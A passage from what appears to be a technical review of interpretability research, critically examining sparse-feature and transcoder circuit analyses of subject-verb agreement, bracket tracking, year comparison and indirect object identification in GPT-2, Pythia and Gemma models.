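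The comparison with neurons is tilted in favour of features. Each error term counts as one node, although in Pythia it is a vector of 512 numbers, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Their "neurons" also include the coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect a compact circuit made of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on the same agreement benchmark. Much of the gap may therefore come from which neurons the 2024 study used and how it selected them.

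Circuit sizes such as 86 or 100 nodes also depend on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the threshold with a mask that switches features on or off and is trained to preserve performance with as few features as possible. On tasks that included subject-verb agreement, the mask produced smaller circuits than thresholding did, and they recovered more of the logit difference.

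The error terms are a more serious problem for the two-pathway account. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, performance fell sharply and stayed low no matter how many features they added. Removing only the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that in a Gemma-2-2B circuit for the same task, ablating the residual error terms destroys performance completely.

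This is not very surprising, since whatever an SAE misses in the residual stream is lost to all later layers. Replacing Pythia's residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer raises the model's average prediction error by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, while doing the same to an attention output raises it by at most 0.05. But it means a good part of what the circuit transmits has no readable content. Marks and colleagues assign error terms in their diagram to groups such as "noun number" by their position or by the groups they connect with, so an arrow from the subject to the verb may run through a vector that nobody has interpreted.

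In the reverse experiment, the researchers ablated nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, including every error term. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb. Getting the same result with neurons took hundreds of ablations in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Without the features, the error terms evidently don't carry enough information about the subject's number for the model to choose the right verb. This is good evidence that the features are necessary, but the evidence that the annotated ones are sufficient is much weaker.

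### How far to trust the labels

Human raters found the features in the relative-clause circuit fairly easy to interpret. The 30 features with the largest effects scored an average of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the 30 most influential neurons. However, Marks and colleagues found that raters often described a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked its grammatical role ("plural nouns"), which is what matters for this task. The researchers wrote the labels in the circuit diagrams themselves and concede that another annotator might choose different ones.

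The best evidence in "Sparse Feature Circuits" that a feature's label predicts what it does comes from a different task. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the rate at which the classifier's output matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing.

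Reading the labels clearly worked for the biography classifier, but that only modestly supports the labels in the agreement circuits. A feature that responds to "she" or to words about nursing is easier to name than one that responds to the edge of a clause, and the raters gave the top features of the classifier's circuit an average of 81.5.

### Prepositional phrases, adjacent verbs and Gemma

The circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", share over 85% of their features in both models. Many features respond to both prepositions and relative pronouns. The Pythia figure is better evidence of overlap because Marks and colleagues used the same thresholds for both circuits in that model. For Gemma, they used a node threshold of 0.073 for relative clauses and 0.5 for prepositional phrases, and the prepositional-phrase circuit has only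 one node before layer 13.

When the verb directly follows its subject, the circuit is simpler. In "The parents", early features detect the noun's number, and later features respond to anything that predicts a particular verb form and promote that form. The circuit for a verb inside the relative clause has the same structure, with "managers" as the subject. These two circuits overlap less with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause than with each other, as expected, because the model does not have to move information about the subject's number to a later token.

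Gemma's annotated circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 223 nodes and, like Pythia's, a faithfulness of 0.21. It contains the same two pathways, plus features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers, which are absent from the Pythia account. One tracker, in the residual stream at layer 12, is active throughout a noun phrase with a plural main noun, except on a singular phrase inside it. In "the keys that the man lost", this feature would be active on "keys" and "that", off on "the man", and active again on "lost". The trackers promote matching verb forms at every position where they are active, especially at the last word of the phrase.

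The researchers could not interpret some of the features in Gemma's circuit and left them out of the annotation. These features are active almost only on the marker that opens every text, but they can have large effects on the output.

### What this adds to the 2021 account

The feature circuits divide the sentences into the same two groups as the agreement mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. However, many of the features that detect noun number and promote verb forms in the simple circuit also appear in the relative-clause circuit. This overlap supports the simpler reading of the 2021 results, in which models have one way of choosing verb forms and add a copying step when other words separate the subject from the verb. The evidence from feature circuits covers only Pythia and Gemma.

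The finding that the model uses some of the same features for relative clauses and prepositional phrases is partly new. The 2021 study had already found that similar structures rely on similar neurons, and the feature analysis adds that the shared parts have interpretable roles and include the boundary detectors. However, two circuits can contain the same features and use them differently. A stronger test would take the value of a boundary feature from a sentence with a prepositional phrase, insert it into one with a relative clause, and check whether the model's choice of verb changes as expected. Marks and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

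The boundary detectors are the best candidate for a new mechanism in Pythia. Nothing in the neuron study had suggested that a model marks the edge of a phrase and uses the mark to get the verb right. This meets the first condition set out earlier, that the account should name a variable or route the older one lacked. It does not meet the second, confirmation by an experiment that doesn't rely on the dictionary. Nor does the paper report the simpler experiment of ablating only the boundary features and checking whether the model starts to make the verb agree with "managers". The evidence for the features' role is that they are in the graph, have edges to the right places, and are most active on examples that the researchers interpreted as clause boundaries. The separation into two pathways also comes from reading the graph.

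The number trackers in Gemma have better support. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had used patching to locate information about the subject at "that" and at the verb of the relative clause in the older Gemma 2B. That result would lead one to expect a tracker that stays active through the noun phrase. Such a tracker might also explain why head 13.7 in that model attends so broadly, because the number would be available at many positions. Connecting the two models this way is conjecture, but the observation that the number is present at intermediate positions does not depend on a dictionary.

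The remaining steps are mostly what one would have guessed, but more clearly labeled. Something registers the noun's number, attention carries that information to the last position, and something there promotes the matching verb.

### Garden-path sentences

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller came closer to testing features for clause boundaries. They used the same Pythia SAEs to study garden-path sentences, which invite a reading that later words rule out. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is the thing signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Pythia prefers the comma. They found a circuit of 65 features for such sentences, with a faithfulness of 3.48, and one of 155 features for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", with a faithfulness of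 0.20. The first score means that the circuit's preference, measured from the ablated baseline, was more than three times the full model's, probably because the circuit lacks features that push the other way. To reverse the preference, they switched subject features on and object features off at "bill", and moved the activity of end-of-clause features from "bill" to "signed". The model then preferred "was", and the same intervention worked on nearly 8,000 more sentences. Changing an equal number of random features had no effect. On ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, and a separate classifier trained to read sentence structure from the residual stream also gave both readings some probability. In Gemma-2-2B, changing only the subject and object features was enough to reverse the preference. The Pythia experiment changed all three groups of features together,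 so it does not show how much the end-of-clause features contributed, and Hanna and Mueller did not test the edges between features.

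## Brackets and year comparisons rebuilt with transcoders, 2024 to 2025

In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the 2 is inside two pairs of brackets, the 3 is inside one and the 4 is outside. A model that writes code has to track this nesting. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues described how GPT-2 small begins to do so in its first two layers. A month later, Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the comparison of years, where earlier work had found which MLPs matter but not how they make the comparison. Both groups replaced MLPs with transcoders to follow individual features through them.

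### Turning the model into sums

Ge and colleagues trained SAEs for the word embeddings and for the output of every attention layer, and a transcoder for every MLP. Any vector in the residual stream is then a sum of features, error terms and an encoding of the token's position. To find out what activates a given feature on a given text, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for that text, along with the rescaling it applies before each layer. The ReLU in the dictionaries is no obstacle, because it leaves positive values unchanged and features at zero drop out. The activity of a feature u is then a weighted sum of the activities of earlier features v:

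a_u = Σᵥ k_vu · a_v

Here k_vu is the strength of the connection from v to u. Marks and colleagues had to estimate such effects from slopes. Ge and colleagues compute exact sums, but only for one text at a time and only for the transcoders' version of the MLPs. They treat why heads attend where they do as a separate problem.

The full graph has far too many nodes to read, so they prune it with a method they call hierarchical attribution. Each node gets a score for its effect on the target, which can be a logit or another feature:

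score of v = a_v × (slope of the target with respect to a_v)

The usual procedure scores every node and then deletes the weak ones. Hierarchical attribution works backwards from the target and deletes weak nodes along the way, so effects that pass through a deleted node don't count toward the scores of earlier nodes. Suppose an early feature acts only through ten later ones, each with a score of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. The usual procedure gives the early feature a score of 0.5 and keeps it, but deletes all ten features that connect it to the target. Hierarchical attribution deletes the early feature too. On 20 indirect-object sentences, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the logit than the usual procedure did with graphs of the same size.

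As published, the procedure deletes every node that scores below a positive threshold, including any node that lowers the target. It would have removed half of the bracket circuit. Ge and colleagues instead found that circuit by inspecting direct contributions, which is manageable in the first two layers.

Because the graph is linear, the scores of its starting points (the word and position embeddings) add up to the target's activity in the pruned graph. The researchers can measure how much a circuit recovers without ablating anything, so backup heads cannot distort the result. But they never observe what GPT-2 does without the circuit, and they discard all the error terms at the start.

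### Inside the brackets

The target in the bracket analysis is a feature in the attention output of layer 1, the model's second layer. It activates on tokens inside square brackets, and more strongly the deeper the brackets are nested. There is a similar feature for round brackets.

An opening-bracket feature in the first MLP activates the square-bracket feature, and a closing-bracket feature in the same MLP suppresses it. Both act mainly through head 1.1. This head attends to earlier brackets regardless of the current token, mostly because of a constant bias, and copies their information. At the 2 in the example, it can copy from two opening brackets, which explains why the square-bracket feature's activity rises with depth. At the 3, it also copies from a closing bracket, which lowers that activity.

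In one sentence, the paper describes the feature that drives this as "activated by token '1'", which is probably a mistake. The heading above that sentence and the figure caption both refer to opening brackets. The head attends to brackets, so a feature located at the digits could not have most of its effect through that head. A feature for the digit 1 also wouldn't help distinguish a 1 inside brackets from a 1 outside them.

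Ge and colleagues report the driving feature's contribution as a share of the in-bracket feature's activity. The share is 104.1% at the 1s, 102.6% at the 2 and 314.2% at the 3, and on average 83.8% of the contribution passes through head 1.1. A share can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. If the in-bracket feature has an activity of 1.0 at the 3, the opening brackets add 3.142 and everything else subtracts 2.142. Most of that suppression comes from the closing bracket after the 2. The same contribution is therefore a larger share of a smaller total at the 3, so the 314.2% does not mean that opening brackets matter three times as much there as at the 2.

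Closing brackets cannot explain the small excess at the 1s and the 2, because no bracket has closed by then and the model has no access to later tokens. Some other contribution must be slightly negative there, perhaps from weaker features, error terms or the constant offset in the SAE's encoder.

The in-bracket feature's activity depends on both nesting depth and distance from the opening bracket, so it is an imprecise measure of depth. Head 1.1 attends strongly to an opening bracket from the tokens just after it, and the attention weakens as the text continues. A token far into a long bracket could therefore produce less activity than one just after the bracket opens.

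No head-level circuit for brackets existed before, so the in-bracket variable and the way closing brackets subtract from it count as new findings. The dictionaries also fit fairly well, with the transcoder for the first MLP explaining 94% of the variance in its output and the SAE for layer 1's attention output explaining 82%. But no evidence from outside the dictionaries confirms the account. For example, Ge and colleagues did not ablate head 1.1 on bracketed text or delete a closing bracket to see whether GPT-2's predictions change. Their circuit also stops at the in-bracket feature, so it doesn't show that the model uses this feature to decide when to close a bracket. They acknowledge that the analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

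### A circuit that predicted its own failures

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, rather than learning a dictionary for an existing model. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is not zero. Each neuron and each residual channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream) then has few connections, so researchers can use these directly as the parts of a circuit. At the same level of performance on a set of simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict text equally well.

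In one task the model has to close a list with "]" if it is flat and with "]]" if it is nested. The token "[" writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 adds these up into a signal that is active at every opening bracket. The head attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is an average:

depth signal ∝ (number of opening brackets so far) / (number of tokens so far)

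It writes the result to channel 1249. A head in layer 4 then turns this into a yes-or-no answer. By default, the head attends to a "sink", a learned constant that contributes nothing. It attends to actual tokens only when the depth signal is strong enough, and it then promotes "]]".

The obvious weakness is the division by the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens has a signal of 1/10 and a nested one has 2/10, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without any new brackets, its signal falls to 2/20 and the model should wrongly predict "]". If a flat list follows a code comment containing a stray "[", the signal might be 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model should wrongly predict "]]".

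The full model made both kinds of error. On long lists, the full model and the pruned circuit both failed, and the failures varied with the strength of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

These tests used ordinary text and no dictionary, so they provide the kind of confirmation that the GPT-2 bracket circuit lacks. However, Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and scaling up two activations to compensate, after checking that this barely changed the model's predictions on general text. The circuit's six channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without already having the task in mind.

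The result for dense models is weaker evidence about mechanism. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so almost any head that gathers brackets from the whole text will gather less from each as the text grows. Head 1.1 in GPT-2 small fits that description, but its circuit subtracts closing brackets, while the sparse model's circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, only counts opening ones. Neither group reports testing whether GPT-2 small also loses track in long brackets, though the test would be easy.

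A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, so this approach is unlikely to replace dictionaries for large models.

### Why models still get parentheses wrong

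A model can contain a good way of counting brackets and still give the wrong answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters, on lines of code such as "print(str(str(512", which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must choose the right one in a single step. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% when it was four.

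Rai and colleagues converted the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP neurons directly into scores for the four tokens and checked how often the right token scored highest. Most of the heads and neurons that did well were good at only one of the four cases. However, head 30.0 in CodeLlama-7B was right almost 100% of the time in all four, while the full model averaged 96%. They conclude that errors occur when unreliable heads and neurons outweigh reliable ones.

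Like the agreement neuron in Gemma, each neuron can promote only one set of tokens or, with its sign reversed, the opposite set. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes a single parenthesis when its value is negative and both three and four parentheses when it is positive, so it can't promote three without also promoting four.

If reliable heads are merely outweighed, amplifying them should raise accuracy. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses. The other models reached similar accuracy with at most 60 amplified heads, except for GPT-2 small on four parentheses, an exception the researchers could not explain. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to raise accuracy to about 100%.

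This is strong evidence that most of these models have the information they need, and the redundancy in Pythia suggests that any single circuit for brackets will be incomplete. It is less clear how the heads obtain the count, because every extra parenthesis in these prompts comes with another "str", so a head could succeed by counting function names instead. The study used no learned features. It covers the end of the process, while Ge and colleagues' circuit covers the beginning, and nobody has yet connected the two in GPT-2 small.

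### Greater-than

Hanna and colleagues had already found a circuit for year comparisons in 2023, while brackets had no earlier circuit to compare against. Dunefsky and colleagues started from a single prompt of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" and traced the most important paths back from the output. These paths led through features in MLP 10 to attention head 9.1, which carries information about the start year to the last position. This result agrees with the earlier analysis.

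They then ran all 100 prompts from 1700 to 1799 and picked out the features in MLP 10 whose activity varied most. A feature in the first MLP contributes to one of these through head 9.1 by

(its activity at the start year) × (attention weight) × (late feature's encoder direction · OV · early feature's decoder direction)

As with other transcoder connections, the last factor is the same for every text. The early features with the largest values respond to two-digit numbers. GPT-2 has only 100 two-digit tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, so this is unlikely to be chance. It is also better evidence than a path found on one prompt, because the connection holds for any text in which the head attends to the number.

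The three features that varied most suggest how MLP 10 compares years. Each is active for start years in a certain range, raises the logits of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. For example, one feature might cover start years in the 20s and promote endings above 30, while another might cover the 50s and promote endings above 60. Enough such features together would approximate "greater than" without the MLP subtracting one number from another.

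To see how many features this takes, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the k features with the highest variance, set the rest to zero and measured the same probability difference as Hanna and colleagues. They did the same with the MLP's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and reaching the same level took many more neurons. With up to 23 features, the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons.

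This comparison has two limitations. Removing MLP 10 entirely only lowers the model's score from a little over 0.8 to roughly 0.65, because other MLPs also contribute. The features therefore have only a modest difference to recover. The comparison also probably makes the neurons look worse than they are, because setting a neuron to zero removes its average output, while a transcoder keeps a constant offset however many features are switched off.

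Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, sharply reduced performance. Unlike the three features above, it raises the logits of all years by about the same amount, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might be why it hurts performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because an exactly equal boost would leave the odds between any two years unchanged and would only make the model more certain that some year comes next. The damage must come from small differences between the years or from the feature's effect on the last layer. A feature can therefore vary a lot across the prompts without helping with the task. The transcoder is also not a faithful copy of MLP 10 here, since even the full set of features performed worse than the original model.

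Later work casts some doubt on the advantage of transcoder features over neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, about half of the active features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These also tended to be the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. The researchers did not study GPT-2, whose MLPs have a different design. But MLP 10 is the second-to-last of GPT-2's 12, so it would be worth checking whether its year features are also mostly near-copies of neurons.

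*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, had mixed results with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30, which fits the idea of ranges well. But one of the most influential features, in layer 8, promoted large numbers whatever the start year was, so it raised the logit of 62 even when the start year was 1790. Hanna and colleagues' neurons, by contrast, did respond to the start year. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and any feature that promotes large numbers will look useful on that prompt.

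The feature-level account of the route from the start year to MLP 10 relabels what Hanna and colleagues had found. The division of MLP 10's work into ranges of years would be new, because it answers the question they left open, but so far the only evidence for it is the features themselves. An experiment on the ordinary MLP could test it. If the ranges have fairly sharp edges, moving the start year across an edge should change the MLP's output more than moving it the same distance within a range.

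## Indirect object identification through features, 2024

In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small relies mainly on a positional signal to avoid the repeated name, but they could not work out what the signal encodes. Between May and October 2024, six groups studied the same model and task. Four of them used dictionaries of features, and one of these four identified most of what the signal depends on.

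The test sentences introduce the two names in either order, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name, "John", first appears after "and" in the first example and before it in the second. The right answer is "Mary" in both.

### Three features at the second "John"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal at the second "John", in the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads. They rewrote the output of layer 5 as a sum of SAE features plus an error term, then set the features to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at this position on at least one sentence, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had little effect by comparison, so the SAE had captured most of what mattered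 there. The same three features stood out when they removed features only from what the S-inhibition heads copy.

Reading texts on which the three features are active showed that all three respond to repeated words. Two respond when the word first appeared before "and", and these matter in the "John and Mary" order. The third responds when the word first appeared after "and", and it matters in the "Mary and John" order. All three seem to come mainly from induction head 5.5. The head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both orders, which helps explain why head-level analysis had missed the difference. The most influential features in layers 3 and 6 also depend on "and", although the one in layer 3 responds to "or" as well.

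Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the positional signal depends only on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They tested this without the SAEs by running the model on an altered sentence and copying the whole outputs of layers 5 and 6 at that sentence's second "John" into a run on the original sentence.

One kind of altered sentence had different names and extra text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". Patching from these sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference. Patching from the other kind, in which only the word "and" was changed to "alongside", preserved 43%.

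Both figures are shares of the gap between the original run and a run with the two layers' outputs at the second "John" set to zero:

share preserved = (m(patched) − m(zeroed)) / (m(original) − m(zeroed))

Here m is the average logit difference. In an invented example where m is 3.5 in the original run and 0.5 in the zeroed run, 93% corresponds to a logit difference of 3.29 and 43% to 1.79. The model can therefore still choose the correct name at 43%.

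Wang and colleagues' best guess was the distance between the two occurrences of "John". The 93% result rules this out, because the extra text changed that distance and the signal remained.

### What the 43% leaves unexplained

Replacing "and" removed only part of the signal. Kissane and colleagues take this as evidence against the possibility that the signal only distinguishes the first name from the second. It does refute the strict version of that possibility, under which replacing "and" should have made no difference. But it doesn't support their stronger hypothesis that only the position relative to "and" counts, because the signal should then have disappeared.

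Some of the 43% may be unrelated to position. The "alongside" sentences keep the original names, so they preserve the token signal, which identifies the name to avoid. This signal probably accounts for only a small part, because the first experiment changed all the names and lost only 7%. The choice of baseline could matter more. Zeroing the two layers also removes anything they output on every sentence of this type, such as the information that "John" is repeated, which the "alongside" sentences still supply. A baseline that used the layers' average output would have shown how much of the 43% comes from this shared information.

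The model might also respond to other joining words as it does to "and", only less strongly. Five further replacements preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"); "with" preserved 47%. It makes sense that "plus" preserved the most, since it is close in meaning to "and". However, a comma preserved only about 35%, although commas often join names in lists.

The remaining possibility is that the model also tracks which name comes first and which comes second. In both experiments the repeated name kept its place as the first or second name, so the 93% result is equally compatible with this reading and the one about "and". A sentence like "After the dog and John met Mary, John gave a bone to" would distinguish the two readings, because "John" is the first name but comes after "and". One could patch the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from such sentences into ordinary ones and see which name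 the name movers avoid.

Even so, this is one of the clearest gains from features on any task. Wang and colleagues already knew which heads produce the signal, which heads pass it on and how much it matters. The features revealed most of what the signal encodes, and an experiment with ordinary activations confirmed that "and" matters. This is the intermediate case described earlier, in which researchers use features to identify the content of something they had only located by studying heads.

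### The same heads again

Ge and colleagues had come across features related to "and" a month earlier. They applied their attribution method to one sentence in each order and traced the prediction of "Mary" back through SAE and transcoder features. They then checked which attention heads the important features pass through and reported strong agreement with the head-level circuit.

Seven of the ten heads they list are in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with the same roles: name movers 9.6 and 9.9, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 8.10, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, and previous-token head 2.2. The other three, 7.6, 3.2 and 4.1, are not, although 4.1 might be a misprint for 4.11. The list has no duplicate-token heads. It also has no negative name movers, which the method was very unlikely to find because it deletes any feature that lowers the logit it is tracing.

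A much cruder dictionary is enough to recover the known heads. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained an SAE on just ten sentences. Half were ordinary, and the other half had a third name in place of the repeated one, so that neither of the first two names was the right answer. The SAE had 200 features, fewer than the 768 numbers in each head's output. For every head and sentence, they averaged the output over all token positions and recorded only which feature was most active, as a code from 1 to 200. A head's score was then

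score = (number of codes that occur only on ordinary sentences) / (number of codes that occur on either kind)

Suppose a head has codes 4, 17 and 52 on ordinary sentences and only code 17 on the altered ones. Two of its three codes appear only on ordinary sentences, so its score is 2/3. The score is zero if a head has the same codes on both kinds of sentence.

The procedure takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. It also identified the negative name movers, which were hard to find with earlier automatic methods. The resulting circuit has 40 heads and a logit difference of 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. The known 26-head circuit scored 4.11 on the same test, and 40 random heads from outside the new circuit scored −2.23.

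O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off score that best matched the known circuit, so these results depend partly on already knowing that circuit. The best cut-off for the greater-than task was about the same, which suggests that it might be reusable on a new task. But they did not interpret the codes. Their dictionary can detect that a head behaves differently when a name is repeated, but it doesn't show what the head passes on.

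### "John and Mary" and "Mary and John"

The more interesting result from Ge and colleagues is that the same heads seem to carry different information in the two orders.

In the "John and Mary" order, features at "Mary" mark it as a name that follows "and". At the second "John", an induction head attends to "and", the word after the first "John", and copies information about it. At the final "to", later features use this information to direct attention to a name that follows "and", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

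This can't work in the "Mary and John" order, because "Mary" now comes before "and", so no feature at "Mary" can record that "and" comes next. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for the first appearance of an important person or thing, which Ge and colleagues call a "centered entity". The first "John" is now followed by "went", and other features at "went" record that a pair joined by "and" has just appeared. The induction head copies this information to the second "John", and the name movers then attend to the centered entity.

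This account suggests how an induction head can produce a positional signal. The head attends to the word after the first "John" in both orders, but that word is "and" in one and "went" in the other. The account might also explain part of the effect of "alongside", because in "When John alongside Mary went to the store", the head would attend to "alongside" instead of "and".

The account also predicts that, in the "Mary and John" order, another prominent person or thing earlier in the sentence will compete with "Mary". It should compete less in the "John and Mary" order, because only "Mary" follows "and". Ordinary sentences would be enough to test this.

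The appendix by Ge and colleagues shows that the two circuits share some features, which contradicts their statement that the circuits consist of completely different ones. The features for the words "John", "and" and "Mary" play the same role in both, as do those for words that introduce an object and those that record that the previous word was "John". Name mover features perform the last step in both circuits. The circuits differ in the middle, in how the model marks "Mary" and what it looks for. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on attribution for one sentence in each order, without interventions on the features.

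Kissane and colleagues found a related difference by following one path, from the features of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the QK circuit of name mover 9.9. They paired each feature that head 8.6 copies to the last position with each feature at the second name in the sentence. The model's weights determine how much each pair adds to the attention score. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this path's contribution over 100 sentences, and all the pairs that involved an error term explained about 15%.

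The features that mattered at the second name were again ones for names that follow "and". The pairs lower the attention to "John" in the "Mary and John" order and raise the attention to "Mary" in the "John and Mary" order. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the S-inhibition heads partly do the opposite of what their name suggests, since they draw attention towards the right answer in one of the two orders.

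This correction is smaller than it seems, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Raising the score of "Mary" by 1 multiplies the ratio of its weight to that of "John" by about 2.7, and lowering the score of "John" by 1 has the same effect. The two operations differ only in how much attention is left for the rest of the sentence. The more informative finding is that, along this path, the model adjusts the score of the same position in both name orders, raising it in one and lowering it in the other.

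If real, the difference between the two orders would be a new division of labour within the known heads. Two groups found versions of it using separately trained dictionaries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary. But both groups relied on features for their evidence, and neither confirmed the difference with ordinary activations, although they could have.

### Features built by hand

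Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, decided in advance what the features should be. They described each sentence by three attributes: the answer, the repeated name and the order of the two. They then approximated the activations of each head in the circuit as

activation ≈ overall average + v(answer) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

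Each v is a difference between two averages. For instance, v(answer = "Mary") is the head's average activation over sentences whose answer is "Mary", minus its average over all sentences.

These vectors make it possible to edit one attribute by swapping one feature:

edited activation = activation − v(answer = "Mary") + v(answer = "Anna")

Makelov and colleagues checked their edits by patching in the real activations from a sentence with "Anna" and comparing the model's predictions. They edited whole groups of heads at once. Editing and patching led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for every group and attribute. The result for the repeated name means little, because the model often made the same prediction with its activations unchanged.

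The approximation was poor when the researchers instead described each sentence by its first, second and third name. They also gave every combination of name and order its own vector, so that "John in first place" and "John in second place" could have unrelated vectors. Each resulting vector was close to the sum of a name vector and a shared order vector.

This is good evidence that the model represents names and their order separately, as Wang and colleagues assumed when they fitted the logit difference with a sum of two signals. The evidence doesn't depend on a learned dictionary, since the vectors are averages of ordinary activations. But it can't show whether the order vector encodes position relative to "and", because in all these sentences the first name comes before "and" and the second comes after it. An analyst who picks the attributes beforehand can confirm that they fit, but is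 unlikely to discover new ones.

The averages did suggest a connection between the three name movers, which work side by side in the head-level account. Makelov and colleagues found that the query of head 10.0 (the vector at the last position that its QK circuit compares with earlier positions) contains information about all three attributes. The order and the repeated name come from the S-inhibition heads, while the answer comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Head 10.0 therefore seems to use the answer that the earlier name movers found. Removing the answer from its query changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The researchers calculated where the information comes from but did not report blocking the connection, which would be a more direct test.

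### How learned features compare

Makelov and colleagues used their hand-built features as a standard for judging SAEs. They trained one set of SAEs only on indirect-object sentences and another on general web text. To edit an attribute, they searched for active features to remove and others to add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target. The search did not use the features' labels, so it did not penalise an SAE for dividing the information in an unexpected way.

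Changing up to six features in the SAEs trained on indirect-object sentences could edit the order and, to a small extent, the answer. These edits also replaced more of the activation than the hand-built ones did, though more careful training later closed most of this gap. The SAEs trained on web text did much worse. Their edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. These results were about as bad as those for a control SAE with random feature directions.

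Still, many of the web-text features were easy to interpret, and their labels matched the known roles of the heads. The name movers' OV circuits read mostly features for particular names, while their QK circuits read features for positions and for combinations of name and position. The duplicate-token heads in the first layer had almost only name features, but the one in layer 3 also had position features. This could explain why changing all the names in Kissane and colleagues' experiment had so little effect. They patched only layers 5 and 6, so the first layer still supplied the original names.

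In the query of head 10.0, the answer and the repeated name both affect the output. The SAEs trained on indirect-object sentences learned a feature for almost every possible answer, but for no more than 22 of the 216 possible repeated names, even after an extensive search over training settings. The vectors for answers are slightly longer than those for repeated names, and when the researchers shrank the answer vectors, more features for repeated names appeared. An SAE can therefore miss a variable that the model uses just because another variable in the same place is a little stronger, which matters for reading any feature circuit.

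In a second failure, the same SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a simple artificial setting, where a solution with many features had a lower training loss than the ideal one with two, even with unlimited data. The number of features in a circuit is therefore a poor guide to how many things the model distinguishes, and it may not be meaningful that Kissane and colleagues found two features for one order and one for the other.

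### Finding the signal without SAEs

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the positional signal by analysing the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler parts:

OV = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part reads one direction of the residual stream, vᵢ, and writes to one other, uᵢ, with strength sᵢ. The OV circuit of a head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. To estimate whether a later matrix W₂ reads what an earlier one W₁ writes, they used the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

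score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The double bars measure the overall size of a matrix. The score is zero if W₂ ignores everything that W₁ writes.

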